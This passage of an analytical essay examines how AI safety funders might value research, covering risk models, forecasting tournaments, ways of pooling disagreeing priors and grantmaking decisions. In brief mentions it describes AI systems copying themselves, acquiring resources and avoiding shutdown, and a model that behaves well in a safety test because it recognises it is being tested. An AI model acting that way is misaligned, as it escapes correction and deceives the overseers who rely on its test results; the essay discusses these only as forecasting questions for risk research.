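Bates argued that funders should put much more money into finding out whether the world is high-risk or low-risk. If it is low-risk, society could treat AI much as it treats natural pandemics, with light precautions and a large response if something goes wrong. On this account, the value of the information is the money saved on unneeded protective infrastructure, potentially trillions of dollars.

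The trillions are a saving only if someone would otherwise spend them, and no government or funder is about to spend that much on protection against AI. AI safety funders expect to give roughly $1.8 billion in 2026. Learning that the risk is low could save part of that or move it to another cause. Learning that the risk is high might be worth far more, because governments might then pay for protection they would otherwise have skipped. But the estimate would have to include the chance that they would believe the finding and act on it. As it stands, the trillions are closer to what Brown, in GiveWell's case, calls the size of the prize.

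Bates treats the spread of people's survey answers as a spread of possible worlds, but a survey of probabilities can't show how much there is to learn, even if these were the right people to ask. Suppose all 42 people had put the risk at 50%. They might all think the outcome depends on events nobody can foresee, in which case no study would help. Or they might all think alignment is equally likely to be easy or nearly impossible, and that research could show which. Information would be worthless in the first case and could be extremely valuable in the second, yet the survey answers would be identical. To tell the two cases apart, the analyst has to ask what people would conclude from particular findings.

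### Attempts at a fuller model

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project aimed to map the whole debate about AI risk. It extended a 2019 diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah that showed how disagreements about AI risk depend on one another. The team planned to ask experts for probabilities, run simulations and let users substitute their own numbers. They intended the model to help answer questions such as how the benefit of an alignment strategy changes if hardware improves faster than expected, which is very close to a value-of-information question.

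*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) presents the map and an initial software version that can accept probabilities. The map covers routes to advanced AI, the speed of progress and how people could lose control. It also covers how different kinds of safety research would affect these, so it includes the second link, which Carlsmith's tree lacks. When the team introduced the project in 2021, the numerical half was still mostly a plan. When writing the first essay, Bates expected MTAIR to supply definitive numbers, but by the second, Bates believed that the project had ended after FTX collapsed.

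Software may now make it faster to build such maps. *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Meyer, 2025) uses language models to turn written arguments into Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked probabilities that update together. The system, a successor to MTAIR, extracted Carlsmith's argument in minutes, a task that had taken weeks by hand. Meyer describes the extraction as imperfect and the validation as preliminary. If the method works well, funders could compare many structures instead of relying on one. But it cannot fill gaps in the original argument, and none of Carlsmith's six steps is about the effect of a grant.

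In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) doubt that analysts are ready to assign probabilities. A drug regulator may not know how often a new medicine will damage the liver, but doctors know what liver damage looks like, how to test for it and how harmful it is. Nobody can list everything that might go wrong with the most advanced AI. Value-of-information formulas average over the possible states of the world that an analyst has listed, so they leave out any state that nobody has thought of.

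Their remedy is to have one team write detailed catastrophe scenarios and underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each, with both groups repeating the exercise as they learn. It is modelled on a US terrorism insurance programme that makes insurers estimate their losses from invented attacks. One of these scenarios specifies the Atlanta street corner where a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium, as well as the wind speed and direction. Carpenter and colleagues want the AI scenarios to include what caused the harm and what might have limited it. That detail could eventually help with the second link by giving a funder something specific for a grant to change.

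### A formula for what money buys

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, goes straight to the relation between spending and risk. Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks how much of its income a society should give up to lower a one-time risk that AI kills everyone. Let *x* be the amount each person spends and *N* the number of people. The risk that remains is

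$$\delta(x) = (1-\phi)\,\delta_0 + \phi\,\delta_0\,e^{-\alpha N x}$$

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending could remove, and α determines how fast spending removes that share. Jones chooses α based on ξ, the proportion of the removable risk that would disappear if society spent a full year's GDP on it. In the baseline case, δ₀ is 1% and both φ and ξ are one half. Spending could then remove at most half of the risk, and a year's GDP would remove half of that, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.75%.

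Society should keep spending until another dollar would buy less than a dollar's worth of safety. Jones values a life at about $10 million and, in the main version, gives no weight to future generations. Because the inputs are so uncertain, Jones draws them at random 10 million times, with δ₀ between 0 and 2%, φ between 0 and 1, and ξ between 0 and 0.99. The best level of spending averages 8.1% of GDP, but it is zero in a third of the draws. If the initial risk can be as high as 10%, the average rises to 20.7% and the share of draws with zero spending falls to about 13%. Jones concludes that spending a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion, is easy to justify. That is more than 50 times what AI safety funders expect to give in 2026.

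This outcome model includes both links and supports a reasonable case that society spends too little, but its second link is an assumption. The range for φ runs from money having no effect to money being able to remove all of the risk, and the range for ξ is almost as wide. These ranges reflect how little anyone knows about whether safety spending works.

The formula is also too coarse for choosing grants. Jones's $100 billion figure implies a GDP of about $30 trillion, so $10 million is one three-millionth of a year's output. With the baseline settings, the first $10 million lowers the risk by about one in a billion. With other values from Jones's ranges, the reduction runs from zero to about 30 in a billion. For any given settings, the estimate is the same for a $10 million research institute and a $10 million fellowship for policy staff. Jones closes by asking which mitigation strategies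 would be effective, and a grantmaker would need to know that before using the model.

### Grants that might do harm

More spending never raises the risk in Jones's formula, but funders of AI policy work can't count on that. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, from late 2020, gives the example of tighter AI regulation in the United States and Europe, which might reduce catastrophic risk or might increase it by giving an advantage to states with lower safety standards. Faster AI development could also help, if economic growth makes politics less of a contest over fixed resources, or hurt, by leaving less time to prepare. Open Philanthropy calls it "sign uncertainty" when a funder doesn't know whether achieving a goal would be good or bad.

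It uses a $1 million grant to show how a risk of harm lowers expected value. If the grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing, its expected value is 40 units. If it also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, the expected value falls to 20 units, and each expected unit costs $50,000 instead of $25,000. A funder that accepts many failures in the hope of a few big successes can therefore tolerate ineffective grants much more easily than harmful ones.

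In the same example, possible harm makes information more valuable. Suppose the $1 million could otherwise buy 30 units for certain. With no risk of harm, the funder makes the grant and expects 40 units. If it could learn the outcome first, it would make the grant in the 40% of cases where the research works and take the 30 units in the rest, for an average of 58. Perfect information is therefore worth 18 units. With the risk of harm, the funder turns the grant down and gets 30 units. Perfect information would again raise its average to 58, a gain of 28.

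Open Philanthropy had no fixed list of good intermediate goals, because its views were still changing, so part of its funding went to research into which goals would help. It also funded work on goals it had come to think were beneficial, advice to governments and companies, and support for people entering the field. But it is hard to find a study that could show whether a goal such as AI regulation helps or harms, because that depends on how companies and rival governments react over many years. GiveWell could learn within three years whether payments raised vaccination rates in Nigeria, and it already knew that vaccination was good. A funder of AI regulation might learn quickly that a campaign got a law passed and still not know whether the law was beneficial.

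According to Open Philanthropy, uncertainty about whether a grant helps or harms is less common in technical work than in policy work, though not absent. An outcome model that covers both technical and policy grants has to allow for harmful ones by letting *p*ₐ be higher than *p*₀. Otherwise it will overestimate the value of policy grants and underestimate the value of research that could show which of them are harmful.

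### When a rough model is good enough

Most of these modellers would not defend their exact figures. Carlsmith offers numbers because they make it easier to see where people disagree, and the MTAIR team thought that even people who rejected the model's outputs could use them as provisional inputs to an analysis. On this view, researchers can use a model to identify which uncertainties deserve study even if it is wrong about the level of risk.

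This works best when the model includes the decision. In Jones's baseline, the first dollar of spending is worth about three times its cost. If the initial risk, the removable share or the effectiveness of spending were five times smaller, the best level of spending would be zero. The model therefore has thresholds at which the decision changes, and it shows that a government deciding how much to spend should care as much about whether safety work succeeds as about how large the danger is, even if it doesn't accept the 8.1% figure.

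A rough model can also make grants easier to compare. If two grants both aim to make safe systems easier to build, they act on the same step of Carlsmith's tree, and the other five steps cancel out. The funder needs to know only which grant lowers that step's probability more. If the grants act on different steps, the funder can use the tree to convert between them, since lowering the third step's probability by one percentage point reduces the overall risk about as much as lowering the fourth's by 1.6 points. Both shortcuts depend on the steps being separate, and a grant that affected several at once would need a fuller calculation.

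The defence is weaker when the model is used to rank research questions. Bates reported that experts and non-experts differed mainly over whether people could contain a misbehaving AI, and that this explained almost all of the gap between the experts' total of 29.6% and the 18.7% for all 42 respondents. But using the survey's averages, replacing the full group's answer to that question with the experts' answer raises 18.7% to about 25%, which closes only a little over half of the gap. Bates also gave inconsistent answers about which question would best reveal whether the world is high-risk or low-risk. In the earlier version of the essay, Bates chose the ease of alignment. In the later version, Bates chose the chance of stopping an AI that already has substantial resources in the summary, but still chose the ease of alignment in the conclusion. A funder would commission quite different studies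 depending on which answer it followed.

Analysts can't use a model to rank an uncertainty that it leaves out. Carlsmith's model has no number for the effect of grants, so varying its six probabilities can't show whether that effect matters more than any of them. Jones's model does include the effect, which is one of the few inputs that can reduce the best level of spending to zero.

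## Whose probabilities should the calculation use?

Even with an agreed outcome model, a funder would have to assign a probability to each state of the world. Well-informed people's estimates of the risk from AI differ by a factor of more than 100, so the funder has to decide whose estimates to use. That decision can change the estimated value of the same research from almost nothing to a large amount.

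### Forecasters who did not persuade each other

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. Its 169 participants were experts on particular risks and "superforecasters", generalists with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance that it would cause extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%.

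In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the participants had four months and an incentive to share their best arguments, but neither side materially changed the other's views. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* summarises Robert Aumann's theorem that rational people with identical priors cannot go on disagreeing once their current probabilities are common knowledge, but adds that identical priors are a doubtful assumption. Karger and colleagues suspect that the forecasters were looking for evidence to confirm what they already believed, with little risk that events would soon prove them wrong.

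Some readers thought the two sides had not engaged enough. The institute therefore ran a smaller, more intensive project in April and May 2023, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and the other eleven were domain experts concerned about AI. Open Philanthropy paid for the project, and its staff recommended some of the concerned participants. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant spent 31.

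They forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below 1 million or its annual GDP below $1 trillion for at least a million years. This definition is narrower than Carlsmith's, which includes permanent disempowerment.

The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Little of this change came from persuasion. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them cited the response of governments and the public to AI, which had increased after the release of GPT-4. The groups' final forecasts did not overlap, as the highest forecast among the sceptics was 2% and the lowest in the concerned group was 2.4%.

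Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. The median participant in each group also gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at the cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But the median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. The sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the fact that many large mammals went extinct on most continents after humans arrived.

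### What would narrow the gap

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts. The organisers chose more than 30 from about 250 ideas. Participants estimated how likely the event in each question was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The median concerned participant thought this 25% likely by 2030, and the median sceptic 1%. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the disagreement between the median pair of opponents by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

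Participants would also learn a lot from their own side. The concerned group's median forecast would be 6% if respected alignment researchers changed their minds, compared with 32% if the researchers didn't. The sceptics' most informative question was whether superforecasters would change their minds. But a funder can't commission a change of mind, and these answers don't identify the evidence that would cause one. They mostly show that participants expect their peers to notice important evidence.

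Sceptics cannot expect any study to move them far, because the average of their possible later estimates, weighted by probability, must equal their current one. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can see at most a 10% chance of it ever rising above 1%, and a funder at 0.12% can see at most a 2.4% chance that a study will raise its estimate to 5%.

### Newer forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the panel's questions on catastrophe from May and June 2026. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces forecasts by four leading AI models, which the institute also began publishing in September. The table gives median forecasts of an AI catastrophe that kills about a tenth of humanity or more.

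| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, if AI progress is slow to 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, if AI progress is rapid to 2030 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AI models, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The 2026 experts are less worried than the 2022 experts were, but they are a different group, so the table doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. The AI models' forecasts for 2050 also vary, from 1.5% to 7.5%.

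AI models may eventually make it cheaper to obtain the probabilities a funder needs. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best models now match or beat top human forecasters on standard questions. But value-of-information calculations depend on conditional forecasts, which estimate how likely one event is if another happens, and he lists these among the remaining challenges.

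### Two confident funders and a compromise

Suppose the world is either high-risk, with a 20% chance of existential catastrophe, or low-risk, with a 0.12% chance, the two groups' final medians. An AI safety programme would remove the same small share of the risk in either world, producing 200 units of good in the high-risk world and 1.2 in the low-risk one. Spending the same money on something unrelated to AI would produce 50 units in either world.

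A concerned funder is 99% sure that the world is high-risk. It chooses the programme, from which it expects 198.0 units. With perfect information, it would switch to the alternative in the 1% of cases where the world is low-risk, gaining 48.8 units each time. Its EVPI is therefore about 0.5 units.

A sceptical funder is 99% sure that the world is low-risk. The funder expects 3.2 units from the programme and chooses the alternative. Perfect information would be worth an extra 150 units to the funder in 1% of cases, so its EVPI is 1.5 units.

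Suppose a foundation has one board member with each view and averages their probabilities to get 50%. The programme then has an expected yield of 100.6 units, so the foundation chooses it. Perfect information would raise the expected yield to 125, which makes the EVPI 24.4 units. That information is worth 16 times as much to the foundation as to the sceptic, and 50 times as much as to the concerned member.

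| Probability that the world is high-risk | Better choice today | EVPI (units) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Alternative | 1.5 |
| 10% | Alternative | 15.0 |
| 24.5% | Equal | 36.8 |
| 50% | Programme | 24.4 |
| 90% | Programme | 4.9 |
| 99% | Programme | 0.5 |

The EVPI is highest at the trigger point and falls on either side of it. Averaging two confident, opposing views moves the funder's probability towards the middle, which creates uncertainty that neither person has.

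The 24.4 figure is still correct for a funder that has listened to both sides and can't tell which is right, because its own prior is 50%. The figure is misleading when the average is only a compromise between board members who disagree. If each of them would dismiss an unwelcome result as a flaw in the study, the foundation will pay for research that won't settle the argument.

Resolving even the collaboration's best cruxes might not change a funding decision. The programme in the example is worth 10 units for each percentage point of risk, so it beats the alternative when the risk is above 5%. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate how informative a participant's best question typically was with a concerned person at 25%, who would move to 6.2% or 29.7% depending on the answer, and a sceptic at 1%, who would move to 3.37% or 0.41%. The concerned person would stay above 5% and the sceptic below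 it whatever the answer, so the answers would be worth nothing to either of them for this decision, even though the sceptic's estimate might more than triple.

### Using the funder's own prior

A funder can reasonably use its own probabilities, since the calculation is meant to improve its own decision. If it thinks the sceptics know something, it should already have moved its estimate towards theirs. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project argued that concerned people should move their estimates towards the sceptics', because an argument that fails to persuade smart people with good forecasting records is probably too weak to overcome the usual unreliability of long arguments about the future.

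An overconfident funder will undervalue research. If people who say they are 99% sure are right only 90% of the time, the correct EVPI is 4.9 units for the concerned funder and 15 for the sceptic, about ten times what each would calculate. A funder using its own prior should therefore check how much the EVPI changes under a slightly less confident prior.

The calculation also changes if the person paying for the research isn't the one who will use it. Suppose the concerned funder could buy perfect information for the sceptical funder, who would otherwise choose the alternative. The concerned funder would expect a 99% chance that the sceptic switches and gains 150 units, so it would value the information at 148.5 units. By the same reasoning, the sceptic would value informing the concerned funder at 48.3 units. Each would therefore pay a lot to correct the other but almost nothing to check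 its own view. However, both figures assume evidence that the other side would accept, and the collaboration's participants had trouble finding any.

### Pooling opinions

A funder that wants to use several people's forecasts has to choose how to combine them. The ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%. The geometric mean of odds, which Bates used for his headline figure, gives 1.7%. The trigger in the example is 5%, so the funder would choose the programme if it used the average and the alternative if it used the geometric mean.

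The ordinary average suits a funder who thinks one of the forecasters is right but doesn't know which. A 50% chance that the risk is 20% adds 10 percentage points to the average, however low the other forecast is. New evidence can also shift the weights towards whoever predicted it better. The geometric method keeps the weights fixed, and it gives the same result whether the funder pools the forecasts before or after everyone updates on the same evidence. It also gives a lot of influence to anyone whose forecast is close to zero.

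Because of that influence, the pooled value of research can rise when its value to one person falls. Suppose the sceptic becomes 99.9% sure that the world is low-risk, while the concerned funder stays 99% sure that it is high-risk. The sceptic's own EVPI drops from 1.5 to 0.15 units. Pooling the two views geometrically now gives a 24% chance of a high-risk world, just below the trigger point, and an EVPI of 35.9 units, which is nearly half as much again as before the sceptic's view changed.

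Both methods also need weights. Giving everyone in the collaboration equal weight produces an average of about 12%, but that reflects the organisers' decision to recruit eleven people from each side. Track records would be a better basis for the weights if they favoured one side. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the institute checked the first 38 tournament questions to resolve and found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Accuracy on these short-term questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk.

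Experts predicted AI progress better than superforecasters did, though still badly. Across four benchmarks, experts gave an average probability of 24.6% to the outcomes that occurred, and superforecasters gave 9.7%. Superforecasters put the chance of AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and experts put it at 8.6%. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviewed 18 months of progress and found that the pattern had continued. Superforecasters underestimated progress most, while AI experts did better but still expected it to be slower than it was. This is a reason to give superforecasters less weight on how soon powerful AI will arrive. It is a weaker reason to discount their views on whether such AI would kill people, which was a large part of the disagreement.

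### Reporting a range

A funder could report the results for every reasonable prior instead of choosing one. This is more honest than reporting a single figure, but the funder has to calculate the results across the whole range, not just at its ends. In the example, the EVPI is 0.5 at one end and 1.5 at the other, but it reaches 36.8 in between. Someone who tested only the two ends would wrongly conclude that the research was worth little under every prior.

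Imprecise probabilities take this approach further by treating the range itself as the decision-maker's state of belief. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), illustrates a related idea with a die that has a star on at least one side and at most four. The "belief" that a star will come up is 1/6, and the "plausibility" is 4/6. CSET argues that AI risk is similar because most of the uncertainty comes from ignorance, not chance.

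A funder who uses a range of probabilities also needs a rule for choosing between options. One cautious rule is to choose the option with the best worst case. If the probability of a high-risk world could be anywhere from 1% to 99%, the programme's expected yield could be as low as 3.2 units, so the cautious funder chooses the alternative, which yields 50. Perfect information would then be worth 1.5 units if the probability is 1% and 148.5 units if it is 99%.

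### When free evidence can hurt

With a single prior, free evidence never makes a decision worse in expectation. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967). In the notation used earlier, the theorem is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_a \mathbb{E}\{\mathrm{NB}_a(\theta)\mid Y\}\right] \;\ge\; \max_a \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{NB}_a(\theta)\right]$$

The theorem holds because, whatever the study shows, the funder can still take the option it would have chosen without the study. Choosing the best option after each result is therefore at least as good as sticking with the original one, so it is at least as good on average. The gain is positive if at least one possible result would make another option strictly better. The theorem assumes that the funder updates by Bayes' rule, that the study costs nothing, and that reading it doesn't change the options or their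 outcomes.

Good's theorem can fail for a funder with imprecise probabilities. Suppose a cautious funder gives the high-risk world a probability of exactly 50%, so it expects 100.6 units from the programme. It can get a free study that is either 90% accurate or no better than a coin toss. The funder has no idea which, and refuses to put a probability on it.

If the study indicates a high-risk world, the funder stays with the programme. After a low-risk result, the programme's expected yield is 21.1 units if the study is accurate and still 100.6 if it is noise. The cautious funder decides by the worst case, 21.1, and switches to the alternative.

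Before seeing the study, the funder can predict that it will do this. At that point, the worst case is that the study is noise and has a 50% chance of leading the funder to reject the better option. The expected yield would then be 75.3 units, the average of 100.6 and 50. Without the study it is 100.6, so the funder should turn down the free evidence.

The loss arises because the funder's worst case changes from the study being useless to the study being right once it gives a low-risk result. A funder with a single prior would avoid this loss. If it thought the two accuracies equally likely, it would treat the study as 70% accurate, expect 60.8 units from the programme even after a low-risk result, and stay with the programme. The study would then have no value to the funder, but it would cause no loss.

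The philosophers Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele show in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (2016) that Good's theorem does not hold for imprecise probabilities under the plausible decision rules. The result depends on how the decision-maker handles a sequence of choices. In the example, the cautious funder could avoid the loss by committing in advance to ignore the study, but under its own rule it would break that commitment after a low-risk result. Bradley and Steele prefer rules that sometimes permit people to avoid free evidence over rules that sometimes require them to avoid it.

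The problem is relevant to AI safety because the reliability of a study is often as uncertain as its subject. A model that behaves well in a safety test might be safe, or it might have recognised that it was being tested. A funder can reduce the danger by deciding beforehand how much it would trust each result, but this requires the sort of precise probability that the funder was trying to avoid by using a range.

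### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

Some critics think that using such probabilities gives guesses too much authority. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) jokes that people who find the subject too complicated can just make up a number. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) makes the most detailed case.

They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to use the frequency of similar past events, as car insurers do, but no past event is similar enough to extinction caused by AI. The second is to derive it from a reliable theory. Scientists can do this for asteroid impacts because they know how their frequency falls with size, but nobody has an equivalent theory of technology and government. The third is to ask people to trust the forecaster's judgement.

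A good track record would support that trust, but Narayanan and Kapoor show that it can't reveal whether someone exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never reports anything below 1%. With a standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be confident of telling them apart. By the same formula, it would take about 160,000 if the minimum were 5%, the trigger in the example. Narayanan and Kapoor also think existing estimates are probably too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to become AI safety researchers or forecasters.

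Forecasters reply that people who reject probabilities still rely on them. Anyone who calls a risk "negligible" has made an estimate, but one too vague to check. Forecasters also see changing forecasts as useful. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimated chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on February 11, 2022, while newspapers and politicians were giving conflicting signals. Russia invaded 13 days later. But that forecast concerned a familiar kind of event and was soon tested, so the objection that extinction from AI is different remains unanswered.

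A better reply is that a funder can't avoid the question. If it chooses the alternative in the example, it is acting as though the risk is below 5%. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar commitment when they say restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A commenter on their essay asked how they could be confident of that if the risks are so hard to estimate.

Their argument is also mainly about governments, which need to justify restrictions to citizens who may reasonably disagree. They don't object to academic forecasting and allow that it may help private decision-makers. A foundation spending its own money doesn't need the same public justification, but its numbers may still be wrong. A value-of-information calculation is particularly sensitive to such errors because it depends on the funder's confidence as well as its best estimate.

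Another commenter pointed out that forecasts of AI catastrophe already take into account the safety work that forecasters expect, which better forecasting wouldn't change. Three concerned participants, for example, lowered their forecasts because they expected more regulation. Similarly, if everyone were sure that governments would deflect any dangerous asteroid, the forecast risk would be close to zero, but that wouldn't make deflection pointless. A funder needs estimates of the risk with and without its grant, but most surveys don't provide either.

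### When the disagreement does not matter

A funder can ignore the disagreement when every reasonable probability leads to the same choice. The concerned and sceptical funders choose differently only because the alternative's 50 units fall between their estimates for the programme, 1.2 and 200. Both would choose the programme if the alternative yielded 1 unit, and both would reject it if the alternative yielded 250. In either case, perfect information about the risk would be worth nothing to them or to anyone who averaged their views.

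One sceptic in the collaboration took this position on policy, saying that a 1% chance and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity would die called for the same response, because both were far too high. The groups' medians for AI killing that many people within five years were 1% and 32%, so a government that agreed with the sceptic wouldn't need to settle the dispute. Other decisions are more sensitive to the probability used. In Jones's baseline, the best level of spending falls to zero if the initial risk is 0.2%, and the median sceptic's forecast of existential catastrophe was lower than that.

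If two AI safety grants would each remove a fixed share of the risk, the level of risk doesn't affect which grant is better. The sceptical and concerned funders could therefore also agree on the better grant while disagreeing about whether either was worth making. But they might disagree about what the danger is, and so expect the same grant to remove different shares of the risk. The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about alignment, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power.

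Forecasters disagree much less about smaller harms. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster a 70% chance, that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Experts also expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. These losses differ by a factor of about 1.5 between the two scenarios, compared with a factor of five for the risk of catastrophe by 2100.

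Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Preventing AI-enabled fraud might be one such policy. But such a policy isn't necessarily the best choice at every level of risk. A funder who puts the chance of existential catastrophe at 20% may agree that fraud prevention is useful and still think the money should go elsewhere.

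## Which decision would the research change?

Once a funder has settled on its probabilities, it still has to say which decision the research would improve. For the shoulder trial this was easy, because doctors choose between two existing rehabilitation programmes. AI safety funders rarely have such a clear set of options. They mostly respond to applications, which arrive over time, and they often decide on one before they know what will come in next.

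### Deciding without a list

*Our grantmaking process* describes how the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund) decides which applications to fund. The fund assigns each application to a grantmaker, who writes an assessment and gives a score from −5 to +5. Other fund managers can add their own scores. The fund approves the grant if the average score passes a threshold, which it expects to set between 2.5 and 3.

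The threshold stands for what the fund could otherwise do with the money, as option A does in the $10 million example. An application that averages 4.5 will probably be funded whatever a reference call turns up, but a call might change the decision on one that averages 2.6. GiveWell's bar is similar, but it is an amount of good per dollar. An ARM Fund score of 4 doesn't mean twice as much good as a score of 2, so the fund can't work out what it gains by correcting a score, or how many hours of a grantmaker's time the correction is worth.

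A funder's alternatives also include applications it hasn't received. Suppose a fund can afford one more grant and has an application worth 100 units from someone who can't wait. There is a 40% chance that an application worth 180 units will arrive next month, and otherwise nothing useful will arrive. The fund expects 72 units if it waits, so it makes the grant now. If it could find out what was coming before deciding, it would expect 132 units. A few calls to likely applicants could therefore be worth up to 32 units, which the fund couldn't gain by assessing the current application more thoroughly.

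Research can also create options. The standard formulas compare the best choice after a study with the best choice before it, and both choices come from the same list. If the results *Y* might add some new options, *N*(*Y*), to the existing list *A*, the value of the study becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a\in A\cup N(Y)} \mathbb{E}\{\mathrm{NB}_a(\theta)\mid Y\}\right] - \max_{a\in A} \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{NB}_a(\theta)\right]$$

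Although this is easy to write down, it is very hard to calculate because the analyst needs to know the net benefit of grants that nobody has thought of yet. Josh Rosenberg, who runs the Forecasting Research Institute, gives an example in a reply to Abramovitch's *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026). Forecasters in the institute's 2022 tournament expected AI to reach the top of most existing benchmarks within a few years. They also showed that progress on those benchmarks had little to do with why people disagreed about AI's impact. Coefficient Giving later invited proposals for better benchmarks, and Rosenberg was told that the tournament had played a role. An analyst valuing the tournament in advance would have had to think of the benchmark programme first.

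### "Information value" as a reason for a grant

Funders do take information into account, but usually as one consideration among several. The ARM Fund lists "information value" among its criteria and gives the example of Robert Miles, who makes videos explaining AI safety. The fund's team first supported Miles through another fund when other funders doubted the value of technical communication outside papers and long blog posts, partly to find out whether videos could work. The team now considers the grant one of its better ones and has kept funding the videos, which have reached hundreds of thousands of new people.

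That appeal to information value was tied to a later decision about whether to keep paying for videos. The fund doesn't say how likely it thought success was or how much more it planned to spend, so nobody can check whether the information was worth buying. The example is also a single success, chosen after the outcome was known.

The missing numbers can be simple. Suppose a video maker asks for $50,000, and the fund could offer another $200,000 later. The fund thinks there is a 20% chance that each dollar would do twice as much good as a dollar given to its next-best grant, and an 80% chance that it would do half as much. The average is 0.8, so the first $50,000 is expected to do as much good as $40,000 spent elsewhere. But if the first year shows which case is true, the fund can renew only in the good case, where the $200,000 would do as much good as $400,000 spent elsewhere. A 20% chance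 of that extra $200,000 in value adds $40,000 on average, which makes the first grant worth $80,000.

Now suppose the fund has no plan to offer more money. The extra $40,000 disappears, and the grant is worth less than it costs. The fund does even worse if it would renew whatever happened, perhaps because it likes the video maker and nobody looks at the results. It would then spend $250,000 on what $200,000 could achieve elsewhere. A grantmaker could write "high information value" on the application in all three cases, but that would be true only in the first, where the fund would stop if the results were poor.

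### Measuring changes in belief

Researchers can avoid naming a decision by measuring how much an answer would change people's beliefs. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) does this for the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000.

The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. Each interviewee gave a probability of extinction, then described events that were at least 10% likely and would change that probability a lot. They offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the best questions. A team of writers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions with precise rules for deciding what had happened.

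Eight superforecasters, all sceptical of the risk, spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions. Thirteen of the questions later went into longer surveys, which allowed about 20 minutes per question. The forecasters estimated how likely each event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened. They did the same for ten popular questions about AI from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold.

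The study's measure of information is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way of expressing how different one set of probabilities is from another. Let *U* be extinction and *c* the event in the question. If someone's probability of extinction moves from *p* to *q*, the divergence is

$$D(q\,\|\,p) = q\log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

The question's score is the average divergence over its two possible answers:

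$$\mathrm{VOI}(c) = P(c)\,D\big(P(U|c)\,\|\,P(U)\big) + P(\neg c)\,D\big(P(U|\neg c)\,\|\,P(U)\big)$$

McCaslin and colleagues then divide this score by that of a perfect question, whose answer would reveal whether extinction will happen. The result is the share of a person's uncertainty that answering the original question is expected to remove. Without this step, people who start with a probability of extinction near zero would give every question a tiny score, because they have little uncertainty to remove.

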